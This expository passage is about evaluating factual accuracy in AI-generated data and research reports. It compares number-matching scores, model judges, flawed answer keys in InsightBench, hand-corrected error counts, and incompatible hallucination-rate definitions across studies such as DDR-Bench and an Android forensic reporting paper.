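A simpler measure looks for each number in the source beside it. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, use this to score reports from Nomad, a system that explores collections of documents and databases. A program extracts every number from a sentence, list item or table row, converts forms such as "$1.5M" to plain digits, and searches the cited sources. The score depends on where it finds a match:

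| Where the number appears | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere, if the sentence has no citation | 0.7 or 0.8 |
| Only in an earlier section of the report | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere, although the sentence cites another | 0.2 or 0.4 |
| In none of the cited sources | 0 |

The check is fast and takes little compute, and it can find many invented figures, but it can't verify what a number describes. In the paper's example, a report states that revenue grew 15%, while the cited source gives 15% as the growth in users. The sentence still gets a full score because the number matches.

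The rule also does no arithmetic, so if a report gives sales growth as 13% and its source contains only the totals 200 and 226, the program finds no match for the correct figure. An invented number scores 0 when it first appears, but if a later section repeats it, the program finds it in the earlier section and gives it 0.5.

Jia and colleagues therefore added a second score, for which a model judge reads each claim with its source and decides whether the source supports it. The two scores ranked the systems differently. These are the results for reports on a set of research papers about AI agents:

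| System | Numbers matched to sources | Support according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nomad | 65.9 | 45.5 |
| OpenAI's o3-deep-research | 64.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT Researcher | 45.3 | 36.1 |

Nomad was slightly ahead on matching numbers and far behind on support. This shows that a system can do well on number matching while its sources often fail to support its claims. These results don't measure how many matching numbers described the wrong thing, because the judge also scored claims without numbers and gave partial credit to claims without citations.

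The lookup program that Wiseman and colleagues built for basketball summaries had similar weaknesses. Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version against errors they had labelled by hand, and it found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It missed a false half-time score, for instance, because the data gave points by quarter. Other researchers had reported accuracy above 90% on this measure, but a high score is weak evidence that a summary is accurate if the program misses most of the errors.

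### Model judges and faulty answer keys

A model judge can read a whole sentence, including the words that a lookup program ignores, but it needs testing before anyone relies on its scores. For example, InsightBench tests business analysis with 100 tasks, each with a goal, a database and a list of "gold" insights that a good analysis should find. A judge scores how well a system's insights match the list. Liu and colleagues found that the original judge, Llama 3, nearly always gave 7 out of 10, a score it had copied from its instructions, even when the insights clearly didn't match.

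When two other models replaced the original judge, both scored DataSTORM above the previous best system. The lead was 14.8 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 19.4 points with Qwen3-30B. Results varied far more in the repair study, where the measured benefit of deleting unsupported claims ranged from 4 to 39 points depending on the judge.

Running a judge several times on the same input is a useful test, but it only detects inconsistency, so a judge that always outputs 7 would pass. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels is a better test, provided the sample contains enough unsupported claims. If 95% of the claims are supported, a judge that labels every claim as supported will match the human labels 95% of the time.

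Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, ran both tests on the judge for DDR-Bench, their benchmark of what models discover in a database. They repeated the scoring five times on about a tenth of the data, and the scores varied by less than 5%. The judge's F1 score against human labels was about 90%. Some of the disagreements arose because the judge required exact figures that the models had left out of their text.

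The answer key may be wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 20 of InsightBench's gold insights for which DataSTORM had scored poorly, and they attributed 45% of the low scores to errors in the key. One insight mentioned printers, although the data contained none. Others claimed without evidence that cities such as Tokyo and London had high retention. Such errors lower a careful system's score and could raise the score of one that invents a claim about printers. The researchers also inspected ten cases from another collection, DiscoveryBench. They couldn't verify the calculations behind its answers and thought many were wrong.

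The 45% is nine insights out of 20, so the 95% interval runs from 26% to 66%. The sample also came from the low-scoring items, where errors in the answer key are likely to be more common, so the 45% isn't an estimate for all of InsightBench. Still, a system's developers should read some of its worst-scoring answers before they try to improve the score.

### Correcting an automatic count by hand

An imperfect checker is still useful if people measure its mistakes. Suppose that a checker flags 100 of 1,000 claims. Reporting an error rate of 10% would ignore both its false alarms and the errors it missed, so two annotators label 50 of the flagged claims and 50 of the others:

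| | Claims | Unsupported in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 of 50 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 1 of 50 | 18 |

The estimate is 78 unsupported claims, or 7.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the claims that the checker passed. One error in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.4% to 10%, or about 3 to 95 errors among the 900 passed claims. The annotators should therefore spend most of their remaining time on these claims, even though they will find few errors there.

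### Why published rates can't be compared

Two studies can examine the same report and publish very different error rates. Imagine a report with 20 claims. Twelve give a number from a correct query, and one of those numbers is misstated. Another claim gets the direction of a trend wrong. Three more name causes that the data can't confirm or refute, and one of those causes happens to be real. The other claims are all supported. Four of the definitions used in published work would give these results:

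| What counts as an error | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support | Das and colleagues | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| A statement that is untrue in the world | Thomson and Reiter | 4 errors |
| A number that doesn't match the cited result | Liu and colleagues, on DataSTORM | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| A true fact that the inputs can't supply | Liu, Yu and colleagues, on DDR-Bench | 1 of 20 (5%) |

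DDR-Bench's "hallucination rate" is so low because it counts only facts that were correct but could not be derived from what the model had seen. It was designed this way to test whether models were answering from memory, so it excludes wrong totals and invented causes that are false. According to the paper's text, the rate is zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. However, its results table shows averages from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next, with zeros only on particular datasets.

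Even those zeros are uncertain. The researchers sampled 1,850 insights across ten models and three datasets, an average of about 60 for each combination. Finding no errors in 60 insights is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

The cases they did find would worry a reader of data reports. Some models attributed a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that wasn't in the data. Others received a list of a patient's drugs that the query had cut short, and added drugs that are common for the diagnosis. The hallucination rate doesn't include the mistakes found in a separate review of missed facts, where some models mistook a falling trend for a rising one or made assumptions that the data didn't support.

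The figures in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) are at the other extreme. Das, Ahmed and colleagues gave three models evidence extracted from Android phones, told them to use only that evidence, and split the resulting six reports into 612 claims. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of claims that the evidence contradicted or didn't support, which is close to the rate an audit of data reports should measure.

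| | Public test data | Researcher's own phone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 416 | 8 |
| Unsupported | 125 | 38 |
| Contradicted | 3 | 1 |
| Overstated or incomplete | 3 | 1 |
| Excluded as non-factual | 0 | 17 |
| Hallucination rate | 23.4% | 81.25% |

The 81.25% comes from a stress test. The rules allowed no reportable findings for that phone, so the models should have reported none, but they wrote claims anyway. Das and colleagues warn against comparing the two cases. Including the 17 excluded passages in the total, all from the report by Llama 3.1 8B, would lower the rate to 60%.

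The labels add further uncertainty. Three of the paper's authors labelled the claims, and the first and second rounds agreed on 494 of the 612, or 81%. The other 118 needed a decision, which is a large number compared with the final count of 167 unsupported and contradicted claims.

The study also shows why an audit needs several measures. All three models reported all 27 facts the researchers expected from the public data, so a test of coverage alone would have given each a perfect score. But the share of valid citations was 89% for Gemini, 77% for Qwen and zero for Llama. About 60% of Llama's claims in that case were still supported, so a missing or broken citation doesn't show that a claim is wrong.

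A company choosing between two report generators will therefore learn little from comparing their published error rates. It should run both on its own data with the same requests, mix the claims together, and have the same people label them without knowing which system wrote each one. Including claims from its own analysts' reports in the mix would show what error rate it already accepts.
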